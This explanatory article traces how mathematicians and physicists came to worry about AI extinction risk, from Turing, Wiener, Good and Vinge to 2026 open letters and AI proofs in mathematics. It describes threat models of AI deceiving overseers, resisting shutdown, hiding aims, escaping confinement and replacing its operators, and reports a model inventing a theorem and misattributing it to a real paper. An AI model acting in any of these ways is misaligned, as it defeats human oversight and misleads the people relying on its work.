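# How mathematicians and scientists outside AI came to worry about AI extinction risk, and how expert warnings are received

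## What the concern is, and who counts as a non-specialist

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the risk that advanced AI causes human extinction or an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Researchers have argued about it on and off since the 1950s. In 2026, scientists who do not work on AI joined the argument in public. Mathematicians were the most visible among them because AI systems had begun to settle open problems in their field.

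Two statements that mathematicians made in 2026 seem at first to conflict. In June, the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany, Chavarri Villarello and colleagues, 2026) told governments "Don't believe the hype" about AI. In September, Times Higher Education reported that 42 mathematicians in the Royal Society, the UK's science academy, had written to its president that warnings of human extinction "must not be dismissed as 'hype'".

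The two groups meant different things by hype. The Leiden group meant the claims companies make for their own products. One member, Michael Harris of Columbia University, said that the main labs were using mathematics to attract investment, according to The Straits Times' *Mathematicians say 'don't believe hype' on AI capabilities*. The Royal Society mathematicians meant warnings from former employees of AI companies. They also wrote three and a half months later, after a run of new results, whereas the Leiden text describes the technology as of May 2026.

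So one person could hold both views. But mathematicians still disagree about how far skill in mathematics is evidence of skill elsewhere. The Leiden group objected to companies presenting success on particular mathematical tasks as a measure of general reasoning. The Royal Society mathematicians made an inference similar to the companies'. Since the systems now match top human mathematicians in many parts of the subject, they thought it highly likely that the systems are comparably strong in areas such as cybersecurity and biological agents.

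### The terms and the basic worry

Extinction risk is the risk that all or almost all humans die. Existential risk is broader and also includes outcomes in which humanity survives but permanently loses control of its future. A superintelligence is an AI system far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Misalignment is a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its makers or users intend. AI safety is research and policy work that aims to prevent serious harm from AI, including loss of control.

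The concern starts with the possibility that AI systems will surpass humans at most intellectual work, perhaps quickly if AI takes over the job of improving AI. Developers shape a system's goals indirectly, through training, and cannot reliably check that it ends up with the goals they wanted. A misaligned system more capable than its overseers could deceive them, copy itself and resist shutdown. Even a system that did what its users asked could help some of them build biological weapons, cripple infrastructure or seize power.

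These fears are about future systems. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* reports that the 2026 International AI Safety Report found that current systems could not cause humanity to lose control. The article also notes recent cases of AI agents acting autonomously and maliciously.

People who hold the worry often state their p(doom), the probability they give to AI causing an existential catastrophe. As Axios pointed out, some people mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of human control over society. Time spans also differ, and many speakers give none. The table shows some figures in circulation in September 2026, several of them from Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026).

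| Who | Outcome | Estimate | Time span given | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger, safety researcher at Anthropic | Human extinction | Over 10% | Next decade | Axios |
| Jacob Coxon, who had just left Anthropic | AI wipes out humanity | 10% | By the end of the decade | Times Higher Education |
| Geoffrey Hinton, AI pioneer | Human extinction | 10–20% | None | Axios |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | Things go "really, really badly" | 25% | None | Axios |
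| Elon Musk, owner of an AI company | p(doom), not defined | About 20% | None | Axios |
| Roman Yampolskiy, AI safety scientist | p(doom), not defined | 99.99% | None | Axios |

If both reports are exact, the first two rows are different estimates despite looking the same, because one covers ten years and the other about four. Amodei's figure is the highest of the first four, but the outcome he described need not involve human extinction. Hinton himself told CNN that anyone who gives such a probability is making a wild guess. The numbers are best read as a rough indication of how worried each person is.

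### Four groups with different views

The experts in "experts warn about AI" can be several sorts of people. AI researchers build or study AI systems, and many of them have never worked on safety. They disagree sharply. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the field like Hinton, considers doom "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, published a statement on extinction risk. Noel Sharkey, an emeritus professor of AI and robotics, replied in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to a statement on the existential threat of AI* that there was no existential threat and no evidence for one. The same year, BCS, the UK's professional body for computing, organised *open letter calls for ai to be recognised as force for good*, which more than 1,370 people signed.

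AI safety researchers overlap with this group, and some work at frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable models. Hubinger, for example, leads a team of safety researchers at Anthropic. People often enter the field because they already think the danger is serious, so high risk estimates among them partly reflect who chooses the job. Those estimates may still be right, but their average is a poor guide to what AI researchers in general believe.

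The third group is non-specialist scientists, meaning researchers whose expertise lies outside AI, such as number theorists or biologists. Prizes are a poor guide to who belongs in this group. Hinton, for example, won the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics but is an AI researcher.

The public is the fourth group, and it interprets the same numbers differently. Axios suggested that a 10% p(doom) can be shorthand inside a lab for great uncertainty about an unprecedented technology. People outside compare it with the risk they would accept from a plane or a drug, and take it as a safety warning.

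The third group is hard to define because "outside AI" can mean outside the discipline or outside the industry. The Royal Society mathematicians cared about the industry, and their *Open Letter to Paul Nurse* opens with the statement that none of them has "any significant involvement with AI companies". Ben Green, an Oxford mathematician, explained why this mattered in *Open letter from Fellows of the Royal Society on AI existential risk* (2026), a guest post on the blog of Terence Tao, perhaps the best-known living mathematician. Green wrote that people tend to ask whether the warnings are just company hype, and that mathematicians can see "independently" that the speed of development is worrying. Tao added a note saying that he supported the letter but could not sign it because he had collaborated with AI companies. He is not an AI specialist, but he does not count as an outsider by the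 letter's test.

Timothy Gowers, a Cambridge mathematician and Fields medallist, is even harder to classify as a specialist or non-specialist. In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter* (2026), he says that OpenAI has given him free access to its models, sometimes a few days before release, but has never paid him. He also runs a group that works on automatic theorem proving, which brings his expertise close to AI. He regards the group as a reason for him to be against the new systems, because they can now prove interesting theorems without the insights his group was looking for.

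People who are independent of the AI companies avoid the suspicion that they profit from their warnings, but their independence doesn't mean they know how training shapes an AI system's goals. A number theorist can judge better than almost anyone whether a machine's proof is deep, which helps in assessing the first step of the basic worry, that AI may surpass humans. For the later steps, about goals and control, the number theorist has to rely on argument and other people's research. Mathematicians also have a personal stake, since AI may take over much of the work they love.

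### Three things that "threat" can mean

That last point causes much confusion in the news. When a mathematician calls AI a threat, they may mean a threat to humanity, to a profession, or to society as it is now.

The Royal Society letter is about humanity, while the Fields medallists' letter of 11 September 2026, signed by 25 winners of the highest honour in mathematics, is about a profession. The signatories wrote of "a general threat to intellectual work", according to The Straits Times' *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field*. They argued that solving problems is only a means to understanding, and that companies racing to solve famous ones could undermine that goal. They called the goals of the companies and of mathematicians "severely misaligned". In AI safety, misalignment concerns what an AI system pursues, but the longer extracts in Mint's *OpenAI vs Mathematicians*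 show the medallists meant that what people get out of AI has drifted from their purpose in using it. That complaint would apply even if every AI system did exactly what its makers wanted.

Revue21's *Maths et IA* (in French) reports that Hugo Duminil-Copin, a Fields medallist who signed the letter, told French radio he had wept when OpenAI released hundreds of results in October. "They annihilated my field of research," he said. He was describing a personal loss, which isn't evidence of concern about extinction.

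The third meaning is harm to society now. The Leiden group listed warfare, mass surveillance, political disruption and environmental damage, and did not mention extinction. Nestor Guillen of New York University sees the threat as coming from the companies rather than from AI itself. He accuses OpenAI and Anthropic of doing enormous damage to professions, and suspects that they promote talk of replacing people to raise their valuations, according to Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Μαθηματικά και τεχνητή νοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek account of a Guardian article. Sharkey rejected the idea of an existential threat and in the same reply pointed to inaccurate and prejudiced AI systems in policing and job interviews.

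A person can hold more than one of these worries. Six weeks after his post on existential risk, Green opened a Royal Society meeting by saying that "much of what we value is under threat", as Plus Maths' *The end of human mathematics or AI golden age?* reported. He was talking about mathematics. Attention to one worry also need not come at the expense of another. After the 2023 summit, four UK academies, including the Royal Society, used *A joint statement on the AI Safety Summit* (Academy of Medical Sciences) to call for action on both immediate harms and existential risk. But a count of headlines in which mathematicians call AI a threat would mix all three worries.

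### What each kind of evidence can show

Several kinds of evidence help explain how outsiders come to worry, and each supports different conclusions. A historical document can show that somebody had an idea by a certain date, but not that a mathematician in 2026 got the idea from that document. A mathematical result shows what an AI system can do in one field, which may be unusually favourable because, as the Leiden group noted, computers can check formal proofs automatically, giving developers almost unlimited feedback for training. Such a result provides no direct information about a system's goals.

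Personal accounts can explain why someone became worried, but they can't show how common those reasons are, because few people publish such accounts and those who do are self-selected. The accounts are also reconstructed from memory, and people who have changed their minds may remember the process as tidier than it was.

An open letter shows that its signatories accepted its text on the day they signed. Counting signatures can understate or overstate support for what a letter says. Tao backed the Royal Society letter but is missing from its list of signatories. Gowers agreed with much of the Fields medallists' letter, including its claim of a crisis, but declined to sign because he did not want to call one mathematical temperament the right one. Someone who does sign may care about only one paragraph.

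Surveys can show how common a view is, which accounts and letters cannot, provided that the people who answer resemble those who do not. Opinion polls do the same for the public. Neither can show why people hold a view. If worried scientists have read more about AI, the reading may have caused the worry, or the worry may have led them to read. Experiments can distinguish between these explanations. Researchers randomly assign people to read either an argument or something unrelated, and if the groups' answers then differ by more than chance would produce, the argument caused the difference. However, such experiments usually test short messages that people see only once. Researchers cannot easily assign people a longer experience, such as a mathematician's year of watching AI systems improve.

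News coverage, finally, shows what reached people. Coxon's resignation post drew over 110 million views, a figure that includes readers who thought it absurd.

### A timeline, 1951 to December 2026

- 1951: Alan Turing, a mathematician and founder of computer science, says in a lecture that people should expect machines to take control at some stage.
- 1965: I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing during the war, describes an "intelligence explosion" in which machines design ever better machines.
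- 1993: Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and novelist, predicts superhuman intelligence within thirty years and the end of the human era soon afterwards.
- May 2023: The Center for AI Safety publishes a one-sentence statement calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority.
- October 2025: The Future of Life Institute, a US campaign group, publishes a call to prohibit superintelligence until it is reliably safe and has public support. Hinton and other leading AI researchers sign, as RTHK's *Over 700 leaders urge caution in super AI race* (2025) reports.
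- 2 June 2026: The Leiden Declaration appears, with the endorsement of the International Mathematical Union.
- 8 September 2026: OpenAI announces that an unreleased model has solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Coxon's warning spreads in the same week.
- 11 September 2026: The Fields medallists publish their letter.
- 16 September 2026: The Royal Society letter goes to Paul Nurse with the names of 42 Fellows and Foreign Members, according to the organisers' notice, *Mathematicians concerned about the pace of development of AI* (2026).
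- 5–6 October 2026: OpenAI releases more than 700 mathematical papers overnight.
- 29 October 2026: More than 300 people meet at the Royal Society to discuss AI and mathematics. The society's report follows on 16 November, and on 2 December the blog Number 10 discusses it in *The Royal Society recognizes the knowledge production problem* (2026).
- 20 November 2026: Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, claims a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with the company's Claude model. Live Science's *An Anthropic mathematician claims to have proven the Riemann hypothesis* calls it the most famous problem in mathematics. The proof runs to 17 million lines of code, and at the end of November specialists are still trying to understand it.

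## Warnings from mathematicians and physicists, 1951 to 2022

Turing gave two radio talks on thinking machines in 1951, and people who quote him often treat them as one. The BBC broadcast *Can Digital Computers Think?* on 15 May. *Irony with a Point* (Gonçalves, 2023) reprints its best-known passage, in which Turing said that a thinking machine might think better than people do. Even if people stayed in control by switching off the power at the right moments, he said, "we should, as a species, feel greatly humbled". He thought the danger was remote, but that if it came at all, it would almost certainly come within a thousand years.

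The line about machines taking control comes from Turing's other talk, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951). He gave it on The '51 Society, a BBC discussion programme made in Manchester. Jack Copeland, who edited the text, dates it only to "c.1951". Turing argued briefly that once machines had begun to think, they would soon outstrip human powers. They would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by talking to each other. "At some stage therefore we should have to expect the machines to take control," he concluded, and referred listeners to *Erewhon*, Samuel Butler's satirical novel of 1872. He did not explain in that passage what the machines would want or how they would get power.

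It isn't clear how seriously Turing meant this. Gonçalves reads the talks as satire with a serious point, aimed at intellectuals who guarded their own position. Turing predicted great opposition from intellectuals afraid of losing their jobs. He thought they would probably be mistaken, because they would have plenty to do trying to understand what the machines were saying. So in 1951 he was already discussing the threat to a profession alongside the threat to humanity. On Gonçalves's reading, Turing believed such machines were possible and hoped they would spread power more widely, which makes him an odd founder for a movement that warns about them. His main public opponent, the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson, feared instead that comparing people to machines would erode religious belief and serve hostile political dogmas.

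### Wiener on purposes and speed

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, meant to warn people. IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2017) quotes his autobiography on his decision to move from the greatest secrecy to "a position of the greatest publicity" about the dangers of the new technology. His fullest statement is *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960), which he gave as a lecture in Chicago in December 1959 and published in the journal Science on 6 May 1960.

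Wiener first argued that a machine can produce things people have not put into it. His example was a checkers (draughts) program that weighed features of a position, such as the number and mobility of the pieces, and adjusted the weights by going back over past games. After 10 to 20 hours of this, it could beat its programmer.

Wiener also warned about the speed of machines. People steer by feedback, seeing what is happening and correcting it. If a machine acts faster than its operators can follow, they may not know that they need to turn it off, even if they have a working switch. Wiener compared such operators to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles are sound but who cannot stand because he gets no information about where his legs are. People might eventually understand everything a machine had done, but too late to prevent it.

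Speed matters because the machine might be pursuing the wrong goal. Wiener gave the everyday example of a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, which could bankrupt its owner by making bottles it couldn't sell. In a more extreme example, a machine learned to fight a nuclear war by playing war games, since nobody could train it on real ones. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win on points at the cost of national survival. Wiener wrote that people who use a machine they cannot interrupt had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

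Wiener said that even without superintelligence, a fast machine that follows its instructions literally is enough to cause these problems. He had a separate worry about more capable machines, which he compared to slaves. Owners want a slave to be both intelligent and obedient, he argued, but complete intelligence and complete obedience are incompatible.

Arthur Samuel, the AI researcher at IBM who had written the checkers program, answered Wiener within months, publishing a refutation in Science in September 1960. "A machine is not a genie, it does not work by magic," he wrote. He held that a machine has no will of its own and that, barring malfunctions, people get out only what they put in. Samuel had a point about the checkers program, whose aim of winning came entirely from him. But his argument doesn't answer the bottle factory example, where a person also supplies the aim but states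 it badly.

### Good's intelligence explosion, step by step

I. J. Good, Turing's wartime colleague, described how machines might get so far ahead. His paper is Good (1966), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Many writers date it to 1965, the copyright year on *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) in Virginia Tech's catalogue. The text is older than either date. flyingpenguin's *Good 1964* quotes Good's note that he based it on talks of October 1962 and January 1963 and finished amending it in May 1964. The argument runs as follows:

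1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that can far surpass every intellectual activity of any human, however clever.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

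The first three steps nearly follow from the definition. The fourth also requires that each generation of machines can find the next improvement quickly and without steeply rising difficulty, an assumption that the word "unquestionably" does not justify.

Good also needed a reason to expect that anyone would build the first ultraintelligent machine. B. V. Bowden, a computer pioneer, had said there was no point in building a machine with a man's intelligence, since people could make human brains more easily by having children. Good replied that anyone who could build such a machine could probably build an ultraintelligent one for twice the money. In an earlier chapter, Good (1962) had suggested that if engineers could match the latent intelligence of a small lizard, they could match a baby's for many times the expense, and that of "the baby Newton" for a little more. They could then teach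 the machine how it was built and ask it to design a bigger and cheaper one. Good was guessing about the costs, and he wrongly predicted that an ultraintelligent machine would probably be built within the twentieth century.

The paper was only partly a warning, since it opens by declaring that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. In *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, a chapter from his book on AI, Barrat complains that writers tend to leave out both that opening sentence and the proviso about docility. *All quotes from Irving John Good's*, on organism.earth, still gives the "last invention" line without the proviso.

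In a 1959 report, quoted by Muehlhauser (2012) in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, Good predicted an "explosion" that could lead to Utopia or to "the extermination of the human race". He wrote that the important thing would be to give the machines the aim of serving human beings. Barrat is therefore too late in dating the idea to 1962, after IBM asked Good in 1960 to evaluate an early neural network.

By 1970 Good no longer trusted an off switch to keep a machine under control. According to Muehlhauser's extracts, he suggested that a machine could recommend its own operators, see that they were well paid, and later replace them with robots. He proposed an association to study the matter and hoped that people would have discussed the safeguards thoroughly by 1980. In a 1998 biographical note for a computing award, he wrote that he now suspected "survival" in his original opening sentence should read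 "extinction", because international competition would stop people from preventing a takeover by machines. After Good's death, Barrat found the note among his papers. Nobody had read it out at the ceremony, so his change of mind probably influenced no one for more than a decade.

### Vinge, and what later readers inherited

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium on 30–31 March, Vinge (1993) called the arrival of superhuman intelligence the Singularity and expected it within thirty years. He noted that the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam had reported John von Neumann using the word earlier in a similar way.

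Vinge thought Good had understood the runaway process but had not pursued "its most disturbing consequences". He wrote that such a machine would not be humanity's tool, any more than people are the tools of rabbits or chimpanzees. He also argued that confining it would not work. In a thought experiment of his that Muehlhauser quotes, you are confined to a house by captors who think a million times more slowly than you do. Over some years of your time, you could surely give them "helpful advice" that would also set you free.

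Vinge listed several routes to superhuman intelligence, including large computer networks that "wake up", close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human brain. He believed that human competitiveness made the outcome impossible to prevent, but that those who started the process could influence it by choosing the initial conditions. His timing was better than Good's, but AI had not ended the human era by 2023, when his thirty years ran out. An author's arguments about what a superintelligence could do may be sound even if the forecast of its arrival is poor, so readers have to judge the arguments and the forecast separately.

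All four men had mathematical training, but they were not outsiders to AI in the way a number theorist is today. Turing and Good worked on some of the first computers, and AI had no name as a field until the mid-1950s. Not all specialists rejected the idea. Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, wrote in 1966 that programs able to improve themselves would start a rapid evolutionary process.

Later campaigners took up some of these texts and missed others. The Singularity Institute, a small non-profit co-founded by the self-taught researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, drew on them most clearly. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, opens its case with Good and goes on to cite Vinge. Muehlhauser's timeline of early ideas, written for LessWrong, the forum that grew up around Yudkowsky's essays, includes Butler, Turing, Good and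 Vinge but not Wiener. A LessWrong user later posted *Norbert Wiener's paper "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation"* and remarked on how strongly the article overlapped with the forum's own themes. Wiener wrote about those themes first, but the campaigners seem to have rediscovered his work rather than drawn on it from the start.

Muehlhauser says that many of the ideas that Yudkowsky and the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom later published first came up on the extropians mailing list, launched in 1991. Subscribers agreed to keep its early discussions private, so historians often cannot tell who first thought of the ideas from those years, even when they know who published them.

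### A blog, a taxi and a research centre

Working scientists began to hear the argument from people they already read or knew. In March 2011 John Baez, a mathematical physicist at the University of California, Riverside, published a three-part interview with Yudkowsky on his blog, Azimuth. Mathematicians and physicists had followed Baez's online columns since the 1990s. He had started Azimuth to draw scientists into work on environmental problems, and he and Yudkowsky discussed whether someone who wanted to save the planet should work on AI instead. The interview brought Yudkowsky's case to a technical audience that would not have looked for it. It doesn't seem to have led Baez to work on AI himself, and he continued to work on ecology and the mathematics of networks.

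The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge came out of a chance conversation in the same year. The philosopher Huw Price wrote in The New York Times in 2013 that he had shared a taxi in Copenhagen with Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who had trained in physics and helped create Skype. Tallinn said he thought he was more likely to die in an AI-related accident than of cancer or heart disease, a view he had reached largely through Yudkowsky's writing. Price, who was about to take up a chair at Cambridge, introduced Tallinn to the cosmologist Martin Rees, a former president of the Royal Society. The three announced the centre in 2012, more than forty years after Good had asked for something similar.

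In *Our Final Century* (2003), Rees gave civilisation no better than even odds of surviving to 2100, mostly because of biotechnology, nuclear weapons and terrorism. The centre studied engineered pandemics and environmental collapse as well as AI. A scientist who joined or advised it was endorsing the study of catastrophes in general, and might have ranked AI well below other risks.

### The article, the book and the Puerto Rico letter

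On 1 May 2014 the British newspaper The Independent published an article on AI by Stephen Hawking, Stuart Russell, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek, a version of which had appeared in the Huffington Post in April. They wrote that creating AI would be the biggest event in human history and might be the last, unless people learned to avoid the risks. They argued that if a superior alien civilisation sent word that it would arrive in a few decades, nobody would simply tell it to call on arrival, yet that was roughly how people were treating AI.

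Four people wrote the article, but The Independent put Hawking's name in the headline, and many later accounts treat it as his alone. Three were physicists, including Wilczek, who had won a Nobel Prize for work on the force that binds quarks. Russell was the only AI specialist and had co-written the field's standard textbook.

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* followed in July. Its opening chapter, "Past developments and present capabilities", starts with the history of economic growth. In it, Bostrom credits Good as perhaps the first to state the essentials of the scenario (passage reproduced on Bookmate). The book combined Good's intelligence explosion with a worry much like Wiener's. Bostrom argued that a highly intelligent AI system could have almost any final goal, and that nearly any goal would give it reasons to preserve itself and gather resources. It might hide its aims until it was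 strong enough to act on them. Earlier texts had contained pieces of this argument, but scientists now had a university press book they could cite and assign.

In January 2015, GBH's *The Ethics of the Singularity* objected to the whole framing, attacking Bostrom's proposal that people should give machines human values. The essayist argued that if machines cannot have values, the only question is how to make safe appliances, but if they can, they are more than appliances and the proposal is shockingly amoral. The second objection raises a real moral question about such machines. The first concedes the problem Wiener raised, which was how to make a bottle factory safe when it is an appliance with no values.

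That same month the Future of Life Institute (FLI), which Tegmark, Tallinn and others had founded the year before, held a closed conference in Puerto Rico. It brought AI researchers from universities and companies together with people who worried about superintelligence. The conference led to an open letter that called for research to make AI "robust and beneficial" and attached a longer document on research priorities. Within days Elon Musk pledged $10 million for such research.

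Thousands of people signed the letter, including Hawking and many leading AI researchers. Its requests were more modest than its later reputation suggests. It mentioned avoiding potential pitfalls and stated that AI systems must do what people want them to do, but it did not mention extinction, so Yann LeCun could sign it and still dismiss talk of doom. The letter is good evidence of agreement that safety research was worthwhile, but it shows little about how many signatories feared for humanity.

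### What AI researchers replied, and how far the worry spread

Many AI researchers answered that the concern was premature. Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese company Baidu, said in 2015 that he didn't worry about AI turning evil for the same reason he didn't worry about overpopulation on Mars. In 2016 Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, polled fellows of the main American AI association for MIT Technology Review. Of the 80 who answered, 67.5% thought superintelligence was more than 25 years away and another 25% thought it would never arrive. Etzioni took this as proof that experts did not see a threat. Russell and the political scientist Allan Dafoe replied in the same magazine that the poll had asked when superintelligence would arrive, not whether it would be dangerous.

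Other specialists looked at where the idea came from. In *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, a public lecture in London, Wilks (2019), a veteran researcher on language and computers, traced the idea of superintelligence to Good and Turing and compared it with HAL, the murderous computer in the film *2001*. The idea does have links to fiction, since Butler influenced Turing and Wiener, and Vinge wrote novels. Taylor and Dorin trace Butler's version to a letter he sent to a New Zealand newspaper in 1863 under a pseudonym. But where an argument came from doesn't settle whether it is sound, and Samuel's reply to Wiener was a better kind of answer because it addressed how the program worked.

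The same few people were involved at nearly every stage in the 2010s. Tallinn helped to found both the Cambridge centre and FLI. Tegmark co-wrote the newspaper article and co-founded FLI, and he and Russell helped to draft its research priorities. In a survey of research questions, FLI also thanked Muehlhauser, who wrote the LessWrong timeline, and Yudkowsky's institute, by then renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Much of the money came from two technology entrepreneurs, Tallinn and Musk, before the larger funding of the 2020s. When several institutes voiced the same concern in 2015, an outsider could easily have thought they had reached it independently.

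Hawking, Rees and Wilczek were among the most prominent scientists in the world, and their names got the subject into newspapers. But physicists and mathematicians as a group produced nothing in these years like the letters of 2026, although private worry may have been more common than public statements suggest. One possible explanation is that transformative AI seemed far off. The most careful estimate of 2020, by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, put the middle of its range about three decades away, so even a mathematician who accepted all of Bostrom's argument could reasonably leave the problem to someone else.

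### Häggström and Aaronson

Olle Häggström, a mathematical statistician at Chalmers University of Technology in Gothenburg, made his name in probability theory. In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (2024), he writes that his interest in AI and its effects on society had grown over the past 10 to 15 years. That interest therefore began somewhere between 2009 and 2014, probably before *Superintelligence* was published. He calls that book an outstanding modern classic and recommends it to newcomers, but warns that it was written before the current wave of AI.

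He argues that evolution produced human intelligence by crude local search, and that it would be bizarre if that search had happened to find the best possible brain. Engineers should therefore be able to build something better. He admits that nobody has proved such a machine would acquire dangerous goals, and that Bostrom's framework is not "written in stone" like a theorem. He still thinks the framework is supported strongly enough that ignoring it would be foolish. He offers no experiment that would settle the matter for a colleague who distrusts such general arguments.

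Scott Aaronson, a complexity theorist at the University of Texas at Austin known for his work on quantum computing, moved later and in a different way. In 2022 he took a year's leave to work on AI safety at OpenAI. Häggström recounts the talk that Aaronson gave in Austin that November, a couple of weeks before the release of ChatGPT. Aaronson confessed that months earlier he had thought "AI ethics" and "AI safety" meant more or less the same thing. He had since learned that the two communities despised each other. (Häggström thinks this overstated, and finds that most calls for the other side to be quiet come from the ethics camp.)

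It is easy to read too much into Aaronson's move to OpenAI. His best-known project there was a method for hiding a statistical watermark in AI-generated text so that others could detect it. Watermarking helps against cheating and propaganda, but has little to do with machines seizing control. Taking the job also ended his independence from the industry, which the Royal Society mathematicians would later rely on in their own letter.

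Aaronson's views on extinction were less settled than his job might suggest. His blog post *Robin Hanson and I discuss the AI future*, from around May 2023, introduced a podcast meant to explore possibilities outside Yudkowsky's scenario of doom. In the comments, a reader argued that with no evidence, the risk could be treated as zero. Aaronson replied that people had said much the same about powered flight, dismissing birds as too unlike machines to count as evidence. He added that more intelligent species had displaced less intelligent ones before, and that the right response was "radical uncertainty" and urgent research. He called Yudkowsky overconfident and arrogant but gave him "eternal credit" for seeing the importance of the problem decades before most people did. Or perhaps, he added, Yudkowsky had just made a bet that was looking better all the time.

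## What AI results in mathematics persuaded mathematicians of

In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by the twentieth-century mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website listing Erdős's problems, replied that "open" on his site only meant that he did not know of a solution. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, GPT-5 had found existing papers that Bloom had missed, and the researchers admitted their mistake. After that, mathematicians had good reason to check whether any new solution credited to AI was already in the literature.

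### First Proof

In February 2026, *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026) posed ten questions from the unpublished research of eleven mathematicians, who designed the test so that looking up the answers would not help. Each question had already been solved by a member of the team, with a proof of roughly five pages or less, but nobody had posted the solutions online or presented them in a talk. The team encrypted the solutions, invited anyone to try the questions, and released the solutions on 13 February.

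Many of the questions were lemmas, the smaller results that mathematicians combine into a larger one. The team tested only whether a system could prove a clearly stated claim, not whether it could choose the question or invent the theory needed to answer it. They consider those two tasks most of the important work in modern research.

The public models did badly. Martin Hairer, a Fields medallist on the team, wrote that top models mostly could not answer correctly in a single attempt, according to the Greek newspaper Τα Νέα's *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* (2026). The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI* reports that the models confidently offered proofs for all ten problems, two of which were correct. Hairer thought that month that mathematics was "quite 'safe'".

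OpenAI did better with a model it was still training. It first claimed that five of its answers were probably right, then six, but mathematicians soon found possible gaps in at least one of those. Human experts had worked alongside the model, although the rules required all the mathematical ideas to come from the AI. The organisers did not grade the answers or check how independently the systems had worked, so OpenAI's score is hard to interpret.

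Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) fixed both flaws in June with *First Proof Second Batch*. They ran four AI systems themselves on ten new problems, with no human help after the start. Thirty experts then refereed the anonymised solutions much as a journal would. A third round followed in October, and First Proof (2026) published the results.

| Round | Public models on their own | Best result by any system | Grading |
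|---|---|---|---|
| February | 2 of 10 between them | 5 or 6 of 10, claimed by OpenAI, with human help | Informal |
| June | 5 of 10 (ChatGPT 5.5 Pro) | 6 of 10 | 30 expert referees |
| October | 7 of 10 (GPT-6 Astra) | 9 of 10 | 30 expert referees |

The best system in June and October was ProofCouncil, a program written by academics that calls commercial models many times and combines their work. In June it lost one problem to a technical fault. Each round used a different set of only ten problems, so the rise from five solved in June to seven in October could partly be luck. The rise from two in February is harder to explain by luck. The improvement was also limited to frontier systems. In October, a system built on Kimi K3, a model that anyone can download, solved none of the ten problems.

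The referees' reports from June describe AI systems with uneven expertise. ProofCouncil solved a problem about a randomly disturbed equation with a new approach that impressed the specialists. On a geometry problem that defeated all four systems, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro made up a theorem essentially equivalent to the one it had to prove, attributed it to a real paper by the problem's author, and deduced the answer from it. Three systems solved a problem about Möbius bands by adapting a published proof by Richard Schwartz, but two did not cite him.

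### The unit distance problem

In May, between the first two rounds, an unreleased OpenAI model settled a question that nearly everyone in combinatorial geometry had thought about. Erdős asked in 1946 how many pairs of points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart as the number of points grows.

A chessboard shows why this is not obvious. Among the centres of its 64 squares, 112 pairs are exactly one square apart, but 168 pairs are a knight's move apart (two squares one way and one the other), which is always a distance of √5 squares. Shrinking the board until that distance is one unit gives the same 64 points 168 unit distances instead of 112. There are more pairs a knight's move apart because a knight can move in eight directions, while a one-square step can go in only four. Larger boards allow longer distances with even more directions. A distance of √65, for example, occurs in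 sixteen directions, because 65 equals both 1² + 8² and 4² + 7².

Erdős used this trick to show that the number of pairs can grow slightly faster than the number of points, *n*. He conjectured that nobody could do much better, and that as *n* grows, the largest possible number of pairs would eventually fall below *n* raised to any fixed power above 1, such as *n*^1.01.

The model proved Erdős wrong. Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026) explain in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* how the proof extends Erdős's own idea. His grid can be treated as a set of numbers of the form *a* + *bi*, where *i* is the square root of −1. There are many richer number systems, in which each number has more than two coordinates. Will Sawin, a co-author, shows that the natural generalisation, taking ever larger grids in one such system, gives no improvement. The model instead limited the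 size of the numbers and moved through an infinite sequence of systems with more and more coordinates. Existing theory guarantees a sequence in which the numbers do not become too thinly spread. A counting argument then shows that each system contains many numbers of size exactly 1, which become unit distances when the points are flattened onto the plane.

In the nine mathematicians' version, the exponent of *n* exceeds 1 by only about 6 × 10⁻³⁸, but that is enough to refute the conjecture. Sawin soon raised the exponent to about 1.014, according to Senger's *An incomplete attack on the upper bound of the unit distance problem* (2026). The best known upper bound is still *n*^(4/3), so the true rate of growth remains unknown.

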